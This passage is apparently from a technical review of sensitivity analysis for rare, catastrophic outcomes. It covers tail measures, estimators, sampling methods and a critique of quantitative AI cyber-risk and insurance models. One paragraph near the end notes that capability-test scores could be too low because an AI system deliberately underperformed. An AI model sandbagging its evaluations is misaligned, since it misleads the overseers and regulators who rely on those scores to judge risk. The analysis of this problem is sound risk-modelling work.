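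The total-order contrast index gives the share of the penalty that remains, on average, once every other input is known. It is less dependable than the first-order index. For a product of two exponential inputs, Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps found that the first-order indices approach 1 and the total-order indices approach 0 as the level rises. Above about 96%, the total-order index is smaller than the first-order one, which cannot happen with Sobol indices of independent inputs. A low total-order contrast index at a high level therefore does not justify discarding an input. The two researchers propose Shapley values instead, which credit each input with its average contribution over all orders in which the analyst could learn the inputs.

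A level that seems extreme may still be too low. The table compares the measures in the four-input model, where the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%.

| Measure | Level | Each condition | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quantile distance | 98% | 0.002 | 0.48 |
| Average quantile distance | 99.5% | 100 | 0.50 |
| Contrast index | 98% | 0.000004 | 0.009 |
| Contrast index | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.002 |

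If a condition holds, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. At the 98% level, the worst 2% of cases then still include every catastrophe, so learning whether the condition holds moves expected shortfall up or down without lowering its average. The ranking reverses once the level passes 99%. In this model, both measures detect a cause of catastrophe only if some value of the input raises the probability of catastrophe above the fraction of cases in the tail.

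### Expected shortfall when an input is stressed

The measures so far describe what an analyst gains by learning an input. A risk manager may instead want to know how much worse the tail would be if an input turned out slightly higher than assumed. Suppose every value of Xᵢ rises by a small proportion t. For a smooth model, the rate at which expected shortfall rises is

E[ Xᵢ × ∂g/∂xᵢ | Y ≥ VaR_q(Y) ]

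where ∂g/∂xᵢ is the change in the loss per unit of Xᵢ. The analyst averages this product over the runs in the tail, so one sample covers all the inputs if the model supplies its derivatives.

The ranking depends on the level, as an insurance example shows. Suppose an insurer pays $10 million a year for a large, predictable number of small claims, and also pays one large claim that follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 1.5. An analyst compares a 1% rise in the frequency of small claims with a 1% rise in the severity of the large one.

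| Level | Rise in expected shortfall from frequency | Rise in expected shortfall from severity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.10 million | $0.05 million |
| 90% | $0.10 million | $0.14 million |
| 99% | $0.10 million | $0.65 million |
| 99.9% | $0.10 million | $3.0 million |

Severity overtakes frequency at a level of about 84%. The insurer knows the number of small claims almost exactly, so its Sobol index is close to zero, but its derivative is positive at every level. A derivative measures how much an error in an assumption would change the result, not how likely the error is. Analysts therefore need to choose the size of the stress carefully, because a 1% change may be large for a well-measured input and trivial for one that experts know only to within a factor of ten.

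Inputs that are either 0 or 1, such as the conditions in the four-input model, cannot rise by 1%, but their probabilities can. If the probability of one condition rises from 10% to 10.1%, expected shortfall at the 99% level rises by about 1.0, from 100.9. At the 99.99% level it rises by only 0.0005, because the worst cases are already all catastrophes and making catastrophes more frequent hardly changes their average size. The contrast index for a condition instead increases with the level, from near zero at 99% to 0.90 at 99.99%.

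### Reverse testing

Reverse sensitivity testing starts with a worse tail and works back to the inputs. The analyst gives every simulated case a weight of 1, then changes the weights until a tail measure rises by a chosen amount. Many sets of weights would do this, so the analyst uses the set that changes the original distribution least, usually as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Comparing the inputs' distributions before and after reweighting shows which ones had to change, without any new model runs.

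If the chosen tail measure is the probability of exceeding a threshold, the solution for raising that probability from p to p′ gives every case above the threshold the weight p′/p and every other case the weight (1 − p′)/(1 − p). Doubling the probability of catastrophe in the four-input model raises the probability of each condition from 10% to 10.09% and leaves the distribution of X₄ unchanged.

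The shift of 0.09 percentage points looks negligible, but it has to be judged against the size of the stress. The total variation distance between an input's old and new distributions is always

(p′ − p) / (1 − p) × TV( Xᵢ, Xᵢ | Y > c )

so the ranking is the same as that of target delta. A larger stress moves every input further without changing the order. Only the threshold can do that.

Stressing the expected shortfall also identifies inputs that affect how severe a catastrophe is. If the quantile stays fixed, the weights grow exponentially with the loss beyond it. This works for light tails but fails for a power-law tail, where the average of exp(θY) is infinite for every positive θ. Extra weight on a few extremely large losses can then raise the expected shortfall while barely changing the overall distribution. Software will still find weights for any finite sample, but as the sample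 grows, the extra weight falls increasingly on the largest simulated losses, and the input distributions appear almost unchanged. With a power-law tail, stressing a threshold probability or a quantile is safer.

### Changing the distribution of an input

Perturbed-law indices work in the opposite direction from reverse testing. The analyst changes one input's distribution, for example by raising its mean, and records how much the probability of catastrophe changes. Raguet and Marrel attribute the approach to Lemaître. They find such changes somewhat artificial when the input distributions are unknown, but relevant for studying how errors in estimated parameters affect the result. Expert-supplied ranges are often uncertain in this way.

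Existing model runs are usually enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe under a new input distribution. Each run gets a weight equal to the input's new density divided by its old one, and the weighted share of runs that end in catastrophe estimates the new probability. The estimate becomes unreliable if the new distribution gives high probability to values that few runs contain.

Changing a different feature of the input distributions can reverse the ranking. Suppose a catastrophe occurs when |X₁| exceeds 3 and X₂ is positive, with both inputs standard normal. Raising the mean by 0.1 increases the probability of catastrophe by 5% for X₁ and by 8% for X₂, so X₂ ranks first. Raising the standard deviation by 0.1 makes the catastrophe 2.4 times as likely for X₁ and has no effect for X₂. An analyst should therefore perturb whichever feature of each distribution is uncertain, by an amount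 that reflects how uncertain it is.

### Errors in the tail of an input

An analyst may know an input's ordinary values well but know very little about its extreme values. Whether this matters depends on how the model produces a rare event. The clearest example is a sum of ten independent inputs that exceeds a threshold about once in a million cases.

If the inputs are standard normal, the threshold is 15. When the sum exceeds it, this is usually because all ten inputs are moderately high, averaging about 1.6. If the analyst wrongly believes that no input can exceed 4, a value each one exceeds about once in 32,000 draws, the estimated probability of passing the threshold falls by only about 5%.

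For a sum of ten Pareto inputs, each with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, the one-in-a-million threshold is about 46,000. When the sum exceeds this threshold, it is almost always because a single input is enormous. Each input exceeds 1,000 about once in 32,000 draws. If the analyst wrongly assumes that no input can exceed 1,000, the sum cannot exceed 10,000, and the estimated probability of passing the threshold falls to zero.

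A sample of several thousand observations would probably contain no value beyond either limit, so the data would not reveal the mistake in either model. In the light-tailed model, raising the standard deviation of all ten normal inputs by 10% makes the rare event nearly eight times as likely, but a few thousand observations are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within a few per cent. In the Pareto model, lowering the tail index of every input from 1.5 to 1.4 almost triples the probability. When the inputs are heavy-tailed, the analyst should therefore perturb the tail index, because a change confined to the ordinary range of an input can leave the estimate almost unchanged.

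## Estimating sensitivity from few extreme outcomes

Even with the right measure, an analyst can rank the inputs wrongly because the model can be run only a finite number of times. If a catastrophe has a probability of 0.001, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 runs contains ten catastrophes on average, but any number from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising.

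Ten catastrophes are enough to identify a very strong driver. In the four-input model, for example, each of the three conditions holds in every catastrophe but in only 10% of all runs. Weaker drivers are hard to distinguish from sampling noise with so few cases. If an analyst compares the distribution of a continuous input among ten catastrophes with its overall distribution, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between them averages about 0.26 even when the input has no influence. With 100 catastrophes, this average falls to 0.09.

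### Double loops and single samples

The direct way to estimate a measure such as delta is a double loop. The outer loop fixes an input at one value after another, and the inner loop runs the model many times at each value while the other inputs vary. Plischke and Borgonovo (2020), in *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, give the total number of model runs as the number of inputs times the number of fixed values times the number of inner runs. With 12 inputs, 100 values per input and 1,000 runs per value, the total is 1.2 million. Even then, a catastrophe with probability 0.001 occurs on average only once in each set of 1,000 runs.

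Given-data estimation needs only a single sample, which it slices as described earlier, but this divides the few catastrophes among the slices. Plischke and Borgonovo used at most 32 slices, with at least 64 runs in each. A slice of 64 runs has a 94% chance of containing no catastrophe. In their largest samples, of 65,536 runs, a slice would contain about two. Wider slices contain more catastrophes but blur the effect of the input.

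### Kernel densities

To estimate delta from slices, the analyst usually turns each set of outputs into a density by placing a small bell curve K on every output and averaging the curves:

f̂(y) = (1/n) × Σ (1/h) × K( (y − yⱼ) / h )

The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. A common rule of thumb is 1.06 times the standard deviation of the output, divided by the fifth root of the number of runs. In the four-input model, the rare losses of 1,000 raise the standard deviation to 31.6, so 10,000 runs give a bandwidth of 5.3. The ordinary losses all lie between 0 and 1, and this bandwidth spreads each one over a range many times wider. Learning the ordinary loss X₄ therefore barely changes the estimated density. If the analyst uses the same bandwidth for every slice, the estimated delta of X₄ is about 0.02, but the true value is 1.

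Monotone invariance does not prevent this error, because it holds for the exact delta but not for a kernel estimate. Plischke and Borgonovo call the problem the curse of sparsity, and they point out that it can occur with very few inputs. Their smallest example has two:

Y = 1/X₁ + X₂

Both inputs follow Cauchy distributions, which have a tail index of 1 and therefore no finite mean. The exact deltas are 0.31 and 0.46. The kernel estimates did not stabilize, and estimates of the variance-based indices got worse as the sample grew.

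### Estimators from cumulative distributions

Plischke and Borgonovo's alternative uses only the order of the outputs. The analyst sorts all n runs by output and tracks the gap between one slice's cumulative distribution and the whole sample's. If the slice has m runs, the gap rises by 1/m − 1/n at each run in the slice and falls by 1/n at every other run.

In the earlier example of 20 cyber-attack runs, the slice had five, with losses of 8, 18, 35, 80 and 900 million dollars. The gap falls by 0.05 at each of the seven smallest losses, to −0.35, then rises by 0.15 at 8. It reaches its lowest point, −0.40, at 15 and returns to zero at 900.

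The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest absolute difference between two cumulative distribution functions. The Kuiper distance adds the largest positive difference to the size of the largest negative one, and it equals the total variation distance if the two densities cross at most twice. Densities with a single peak can cross more often, although Plischke and Borgonovo say that this condition covers all of them. For example, a bell curve and a heavier-tailed curve with the same centre can cross four times, and the Kuiper distance is then smaller than the total variation distance.

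The estimator for delta has to add up every stretch in which one density exceeds the other. Adding up all the upward steps in the raw gap would give 0.75 for any slice of five runs out of 20, even when the input has no effect on the output. Plischke and Borgonovo therefore smooth the gap with a moving average, then sum the peak heights of the stretches above zero and the depths of the stretches below it.

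One test of the method used a product of 30,000 lognormal inputs, ten of them raised to the power of 32. The output variance was close to the largest number the computer could represent, and only the estimators that used cumulative distributions worked reliably on the raw output. On an easy model of aircraft wing weight, every method ranked the most important inputs correctly with 512 runs.

The new estimators remove a numerical problem but don't change the definition of delta. In the four-input model, even a perfect estimate of delta is 0.0018 for each cause of the catastrophe.

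### Positive scores for inert inputs

As with PAWN, sampling noise gives even an inert input a positive estimated delta. When the event is rare, this bias can be as large as the effect the analyst is looking for.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 runs from the four-input model contains ten catastrophes, and the analyst estimates each input's delta for whether a catastrophe occurs. For a condition, the estimate is 0.0018, which is correct. If an inert continuous input is cut into 100 slices, about 90 of them contain no catastrophe. The catastrophe rates in the 100 slices differ from the rate in the whole sample by an average of 0.0018, so the inert input gets the same estimate as a cause of the catastrophe. With ten slices of 1,000 runs, its estimate is still about 0.0007.

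The dummy inputs and shuffled outputs used with PAWN also show how large this bias is. The analyst should divide the dummy input into as many slices as the input under test, because the bias depends on the number of slices.

The bootstrap measures the spread of an estimate. The analyst draws n runs from the existing sample with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. For distance-based measures, the bootstrap values tend to be too high because resampling adds noise to that already in the sample. A common correction takes the average amount by which the bootstrap values exceed the original estimate and subtracts it from that estimate.

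Bootstrap resamples contain only outcomes from the original sample. If 1,000 runs include no catastrophe, no resample includes one either, and the bootstrap interval for a condition's target sensitivity has zero width.

### The Level E study

Castaings and colleagues compared several sampling plans for choosing runs of Level E, the nuclear-waste model. Level E has 12 uncertain inputs and follows radioactive material as it leaks from a repository through two layers of rock. The output was the maximum dose people would receive. In 32,768 runs it had a skewness of 7.8 and a kurtosis of 107, where a normal distribution has 0 and 3. Taking logarithms brought these down to about 0 and 2.5. Because monotone transformations don't change delta, Castaings and colleagues could estimate it from the logarithms, which made the estimates more accurate under every sampling plan.

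A substituted-column plan starts with N runs, then repeats them with one input fixed at a chosen value and the others unchanged. The improved version fixes each input at only a few well-placed values, here four. A permuted-column plan shuffles each input's values among the runs about N times and uses every run for every input. Random shuffling can repeat some combinations of values by chance. Orthogonal arrays avoid this by balancing the pairs of values.

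| Sampling plan | Total runs | The two strongest inputs | The weaker inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted columns | N(1 + 12N) | swapped places near 1,000 runs; order uncertain until about 100,000 | settled quickly |
| Substituted columns, four values | 49N | clear of the rest by 1,000 runs, and of each other by about 10,000 | sharply separated |
| Permuted columns, random | about N(1 + N) | stable order from a few hundred runs | overestimated and hard to tell apart |
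| Permuted columns, orthogonal arrays | about N(1 + N) | clear at every sample size | less biased in small samples, but no more precise |

The two most influential inputs were the flow rate of the stream that receives the leak and the water velocity in the first rock layer. Five inputs had negligible influence, including how long the containers hold.

Castaings and colleagues' results for weak inputs suggest that permuted-column plans are prone to false positives (treating an unimportant input as important) and substituted-column plans to false negatives, the reverse of what they concluded. Permuted columns overestimated the importance of weak inputs, which can produce false positives. With substituted columns, an inert input scores exactly zero because fixing it leaves every output unchanged. In a test on the Ishigami function with about 40,000 runs, the inert input scored zero with substituted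 columns and above zero with permuted ones.

Their practical advice does not depend on these labels. They suggest using permuted columns until the leading inputs are clear, then switching to the improved substituted plan to sort the weaker ones. On Level E this took about 8,000 runs, compared with about a million for the basic plan.

The four-value plan is poorly suited to studying tails because it samples each input only at about the 7th, 33rd, 67th and 93rd percentiles. An input that causes catastrophes only in its top 1% would appear to have almost no effect, however many runs the analyst added.

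Plischke and Borgonovo returned to Level E with the dose at 300,000 years as the output. On the raw scale, the minor inputs did not separate clearly until about 8,000 runs. Taking logarithms solved the convergence problem but changed the ranking of the inputs.

### Rank-based estimators

First-order indices usually require a special design called pick-freeze, which reruns the model with one input kept and all the others redrawn. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, avoid the extra runs by building on Chatterjee's rank correlation. They sort an ordinary sample by one input and multiply each output by the output of the next run in the order:

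Ŝᵢ = ( (1/n) × Σ Yⱼ Y_next(j) − Ȳ² ) / ( (1/n) × Σ Yⱼ² − Ȳ² )

Ȳ is the average output. Neighbouring runs have almost the same value of Xᵢ but independent values of the other inputs, so any similarity between their outputs comes from Xᵢ. The same sample can be used for every input. On the Sobol' G function with six inputs and a budget of 700 runs, the mean squared error for the first input was 0.0010, compared with 0.0096 for pick-freeze.

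These results do not carry over to heavy tails. Gamboa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the usual rate for a smooth model with bounded output, and they note that such a result requires at least a finite fourth moment, which for a power law means a tail index above 4. In *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis*, Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini (2026) drop the smoothness condition but still assume bounded output.

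Sensitivity estimates can also be unreliable for a bounded output if large losses are rare. In the four-input model, each condition has a first-order index of 0.009. Suppose a sample of 10,000 runs contains ten catastrophes, and the analyst breaks ties in the sorting at random. About nine times in ten, no two catastrophes are adjacent after sorting, and the estimate is about −0.001. Otherwise it is usually about 0.1. The estimates average close to the true value, but almost every one is far from it.

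### The ersatz discrepancy

A still simpler method divides the scatterplot of an input against the output into a grid with about as many cells as runs, then counts the empty cells. An influential input gathers the points along a curve, which leaves more cells empty than the even spread produced by an input with no effect. Puy, Roy and Saltelli proposed this "ersatz discrepancy" in 2024. Their version scales the output between its smallest and largest values, so a single huge loss pushes nearly all the points to one edge of the grid and makes every input look influential.

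Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, replace the outputs with their ranks. They fill any empty cell if at least half of its neighbours are occupied, because chance alone leaves about 37% of cells empty. They show that the adjusted score approaches a value between delta − 0.141 and delta + 0.048 as a random sample grows. An input with no effect on the output scores about 0.05 on average, and with 512 random runs its score exceeds 0.093 1% of the time.

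They compared the adjusted ersatz with PAWN and with a polynomial approximation of the model on 512 randomly generated test functions. The table shows how well each method matched the total-order ranking (1 is a perfect match) and how often it misclassified inputs at two thresholds. A false positive is an input whose score is above the threshold but whose total-order index is not.

| Method | Match with total-order ranking | False positives / negatives at 0.05 | False positives / negatives at 0.10 |
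|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted ersatz | 0.92 | 23% / 7% | 4% / 15% |
| PAWN | 0.95 | 100% / 0% | 86% / 0% |
| Polynomial approximation | 0.98 | 2% / 8% | 2% / 8% |

PAWN's false positives are a poor measure of its quality. Lo Piano and colleagues used the maximum over ten slices, the noisiest of its three statistics. With 512 runs, this gives an inert input a score of about 0.12 to 0.18, so almost every input exceeds a threshold of 0.10. The ersatz had a similar problem when they switched from evenly spread points to simple random sampling, and its false positives at a threshold of 0.05 rose to 69%. They recommend setting the ersatz threshold from the scores of inert inputs. The same rule would have helped PAWN, which matched the total-order ranking slightly better than the ersatz did.

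Like delta, the adjusted ersatz is little affected by the tail. Lo Piano and colleagues applied it to HYMOD, a river-flow model, using a score for prediction accuracy as the output. The score cannot exceed 1 but has a long lower tail of very poor predictions. The parameter that divides water between fast and slow channels had a total-order index of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the catchment's storage capacity, because it accounts for more of that tail. The ersatz ranked storage capacity first, as delta does. With 512 runs, the grid has 23 levels of output, so it cannot distinguish between outcomes within the worst 4%.

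### Making rare outcomes common

Unlike these estimators, importance sampling adds catastrophes to the sample. It draws the inputs from a distribution that makes catastrophes more likely, then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one.

In the four-input model, suppose the analyst raises the probability of each condition from 10% to 50%. A catastrophe then occurs in about one run out of eight and has a weight of (0.1/0.5)³, or 0.008. With 1,000 runs, the analyst gets about 125 catastrophes and can estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 140,000 runs for the same precision. The analyst can also estimate the first-order index, with a similar error, from weighted averages of the loss and its square, taken over all runs and separately for each value of a condition.

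The importance sampling distribution must cover every way a catastrophic loss can arise. If it makes one of them rarer, a few runs with enormous weights will dominate the estimate, or the sample will miss those losses with no sign that they are missing. Importance sampling can estimate the mean of a Pareto loss very efficiently, but it cannot estimate a Sobol index when the variance is infinite, because the index is then undefined.

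Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge. The analyst makes 1,000 ordinary runs and keeps the 100 with the largest losses. The analyst then makes small random changes to the inputs of those 100 runs to produce another 900 in the same region, accepting a change only if the loss stays above the lowest of the 100. The analyst keeps the top 100 again and repeats the process. Each stage reaches an event one tenth as likely as the last, so three stages reach a probability of 0.001 with 2,800 runs. Six stages reach one in a million with 5,500 runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs to produce 100 such cases.

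Analysts can use the final runs to estimate target and conditional sensitivity, but these runs descend from a few ancestors, so they are dependent and contain less information than independent runs. In the test by Derennes and colleagues described earlier, this kind of dependence helped make one estimate of conditional delta about 70 times too high.

Subset simulation also relies on moderately large losses to guide the search towards catastrophic ones. In the four-input model, the largest ordinary losses occur when X₄ is close to 1, which is unrelated to the three conditions. If the first sample contains no catastrophe, the search therefore moves towards high values of X₄ instead. Defining the intermediate levels by the number of conditions that hold would work, since at least one holds in 27% of cases, at least two in 2.8%, and all three in 0.1%. However, choosing such levels requires some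 understanding of how the catastrophe happens.

### What to report

The number of tail cases should appear beside every tail ranking. The estimated probability of the event has a relative error of about 32% with ten independent cases and 10% with 100. If 10,000 runs contain no tail cases, the data are still compatible with a probability of up to about 0.0003.

Readers also need to know how certain the ranking of the inputs is. The analyst can rank the inputs in each bootstrap resample and report each input's range of ranks or how often it came first. Separate intervals for the indices are less informative about the ranking, because two intervals can overlap even if one input ranks above the other in nearly every resample. Plischke and Borgonovo suggest increasing the number of runs in steps until the estimates stop changing, and using several sensitivity measures.

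Finally, the analyst should recompute the ranking without the largest outcome, and then without the largest ten. If the ranking changes, it depends on those few runs. They should still stay in the analysis, since they may account for most of the expected loss. In the four-input model, removing ten runs from 10,000 can remove every catastrophe, and the average change in expected loss from learning a condition then drops from 1.8 to zero. The delta of X₄ would barely change, because it hardly depends on the catastrophes.

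## How current AI risk models treat tails and rank their inputs

Quantitative models of AI risk are recent, and they rely mostly on expert judgement because there is little data on harm caused with AI. Murray and colleagues rank the inputs to their nine cyber-attack models partly by Borgonovo's delta. That ranking is unlikely to show what makes an attack catastrophic, because the models' output is expected annual harm and the size of the rarest attacks affects it only through the experts' estimates of an average.

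### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateur hackers to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware and infrastructure sabotage in between. For each, Murray and colleagues followed a six-step method. They chose the scenario, broke it into factors, estimated each factor for attacks without AI, picked an indicator of AI capability, asked experts how each factor would change as capability rose, and combined the answers by simulation.

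The indicators are two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts were told the hardest task an AI system could solve and estimated, for example, how often attackers using that system would succeed. Murray and colleagues then compared a baseline without useful AI with the best systems of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks.

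Nine human experts provided the estimates for one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight risk models, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

With the AI systems of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing had the largest relative increase, while expected harm fell for espionage and ransomware against large companies. Solving all the tasks raised the estimates significantly further. None of the four factors (attackers, attempts, success probability and damage) drove the increase in every scenario. In the ransomware model that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the language model, sometimes more than ten times as large.

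Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first, so the models' practical value depends largely on whether their rankings are right.

The methodology paper's abstract also gives an example of a claim that the simulation cannot support, an "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". The simulation gives the probability that *expected* annual damage exceeds $Y, as a later example in the paper correctly states. If an attack costing $2 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and no other attack is possible, expected annual damage is $2 billion, but actual damage has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding $1 billion.

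### What bounded distributions do to the upper tail

Each expert gave a best guess for a factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Murray and colleagues turned these answers into probability distributions. They used beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities such as damage. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. If its most likely value is m, its mean is

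μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The fitted maximum can be above the expert's highest plausible value, but it is always finite. Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions because they exclude impossible values. Multiplying bounded factors gives a bounded total, so the models cannot produce a power-law tail, whatever the experts believe.

The PERT formula also limits how much skew in an expert's beliefs the model can represent. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the 95th percentile is at most about 3.5 times the median, and the mean is at most 1.3 times the median. Some experts may think that average damage has a 5% chance of being more than ten times their median estimate. No PERT distribution can represent that belief, but a lognormal distribution can, with a mean 2.7 times the median.

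Narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. Suppose the baseline damage per attack runs from $1 million to $27 million, with $2 million the most likely value. The mean is $6 million. For attackers with AI, the language model raises the most likely value to $3 million but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million. The mean falls to $3 million, even though the most likely value has risen by half.

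Murray and colleagues found that the language model often replaced a wide, skewed baseline range with a narrower, more symmetric one, which lowered the mean. They give this as one reason for the decreases for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The other is that the language model predicted that current AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. The espionage result is weak evidence that AI made such attacks less harmful, because part of the decrease comes from how the model handled the upper tail.

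Disagreement between experts can restore some of the skew. Each run of the simulation takes all its factors from one randomly chosen expert, so the combined distribution can be wider than any single expert's. For the human ransomware estimates, the mean was above the middle half of the results. A single outlying expert could cause this. For example, if eight experts put average damage at 1, a ninth puts it at 50, and all nine agree about everything else, the ninth expert's answers account for 86% of the expected harm.

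Murray and colleagues also compared the tails of the human and language-model results after adjusting for differences in scale. The human results became more heavy-tailed as AI capability rose, while the language model's showed no clear pattern. The comparison concerns uncertainty about an average, so it doesn't directly show how large individual attacks could be.

### Two rankings of the same factors

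The first ranking divides the change in expected harm among the four factors. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could change. Because the model multiplies its factors, they applied the method to the logarithm of expected harm. Each Shapley value is then the logarithm of the ratio of the factor's mean with AI to its baseline mean. They converted these values to percentages by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute values.

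The table shows the calculation for an invented scenario in which AI almost triples expected harm.

| Factor | Mean with AI ÷ baseline mean | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2.0 | 53% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.1 | 7% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 31% |
| Damage per success | 0.9 | −8% |

This is a sensible way to describe what AI changes, but it does not measure the influence of uncertainty. If experts know the damage only to within a factor of 100 and AI leaves its mean unchanged, damage gets a share of zero. Its share is also zero if AI makes the worst attacks much worse and ordinary ones slightly milder, as long as the mean stays the same.

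The second ranking uses delta, which does measure uncertainty. Murray and colleagues charted the deltas of the four factors for each scenario and capability level. They observed that no single factor could explain the distribution of total risk alone, and inferred that all the factors contribute similarly. That does not follow, because one factor could have a delta of 0.6 and another 0.1 without either explaining the whole distribution.

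Delta may also give the lowest rank to the factor behind the highest estimates. In the example with one outlying expert, damage takes its high value with probability 1/9, so its delta is at most 2 × 1/9 × 8/9, or about 0.20. If the other three factors are lognormal and equally uncertain, and the outlying expert's totals do not overlap with the rest, each of those factors has a delta of about 0.22. Damage then ranks last, although its high value accounts for 86% of the expected harm.

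Taking all the factors from one expert at a time can also make the factors' deltas look alike, because learning one factor's value may reveal which expert supplied it. Suppose the five simulated specialists give totals that do not overlap, and their estimates of attempts per attacker differ by only a few per cent but are precise enough not to overlap either. Learning the number of attempts then identifies the specialist and restricts the total to a range that had a probability of 20%. The delta of attempts is therefore at least 0.8, although changing the number of attempts would barely change the harm.

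The density estimates could add a further error. In their uncertainty analysis, Murray and colleagues used Gaussian kernels with Scott's rule, which makes the bandwidth proportional to the standard deviation. A few very high results could therefore widen the bandwidth and blur the density of the ordinary results, as in the four-input model. Computing the densities from the logarithm of the harm would reduce this problem.

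The methodology paper describes a more suitable goal for sensitivity analysis, finding the parameter whose uncertainty matters most for the upper bound on risk. An analyst could do this with the existing simulation runs by taking the 1% with the highest expected harm and comparing each factor's distribution in those runs with its overall distribution, as target delta does. Treating the choice of expert as an input would show how much of the upper tail comes from disagreement among experts. To study the largest attacks themselves, the analyst would have to add a distribution for how damage varies between attacks.

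### AI catastrophes as insurance claims

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. In one exercise, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a similar process for AI. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat this many times and publish the results after each round.

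The mathematical model behind the proposal is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a random loss Z. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. Unlike the cyber-attack models, this one describes the losses themselves, including their variation from year to year.

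Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Their estimate covers the first two groups. They prove that an analyst who notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk underestimates its expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. The proof assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, so it cannot show that speculation improves accuracy in practice.

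They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average zero, which may not be true for unprecedented events. If an underwriter is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average estimate is about five times the true loss. As Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, there is no observed catastrophe to check the estimate against.

Carpenter and colleagues leave the distribution of Z fairly open but assume that it has a finite mean and that its moments come from a moment-generating function, the average of exp(θZ) for different values of θ. The usual definition requires this average to be finite for some positive θ, which excludes every heavy tail. They say their framework can also handle distributions with extreme losses, and cite other researchers' work on such processes. A compound Poisson process can have heavy-tailed losses,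 but their formulas for the precision of the estimates require a finite variance, so the formulas fail when the tail index is 2 or less.

By themselves, λ and ξ also cannot describe the tail. Suppose the average loss is $3 million. If losses are exponentially distributed, the chance that a given loss exceeds $100 million is about three in a quadrillion. If they follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 1.5, the chance is one in a thousand. Both distributions give the same expected annual loss for any given λ.

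The choice of output also affects which parameter matters most. The table starts from the Pareto case and changes one parameter at a time.

| Change | Expected annual loss | Frequency of losses above $1 billion | Frequency of losses above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes 10% more frequent | +10% | +10% | +10% |
| Every loss 10% larger | +10% | +15% | +15% |
| Tail index 1.4 instead of 1.5 | +17% | +100% | +298% |

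A 10% error in frequency has the same effect on expected loss as a 10% error in average severity. An analyst who sees only λ and ξ would therefore work on whichever is less certain in percentage terms. At high thresholds the tail index matters far more than either, but underwriters asked only for a probability and an average loss would never estimate it. They could also give the probability of exceeding each of several loss levels, which would give some information about the tail.

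### Dependence, thresholds and missing scenarios

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, usually without justification. The researchers think this assumption is often wrong for AI, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling the links between parameters takes a lot of work, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

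Dependence between inputs can raise expected harm even when each input's average stays the same. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and their probability of success is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If the two are independent, the expected number of successes is 0.30. If easier attacks attract more attackers, so that both are high or both are low, it is 0.51. Murray and colleagues say that their method leaves out the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers.

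Murray and colleagues also describe a common cause that could affect every scenario at once. The models treat scores on capability tests as accurate, but a score may be too low because the testers did not draw out the system's full ability or because the system deliberately underperformed. Either problem would make all the risk estimates too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such errors, if included, would dominate every other parameter. It could therefore be an important tail driver, but a sensitivity analysis cannot rank it because the models leave it out.

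Some regulators define catastrophic risk by the size of an event. Jackson and colleagues cite a Californian law that covers events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. For such a law, the useful output is the probability that an event passes the threshold, and target sensitivity is the natural way to rank the inputs. Jackson and others have proposed a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a chosen risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow very quickly with the number of causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination.

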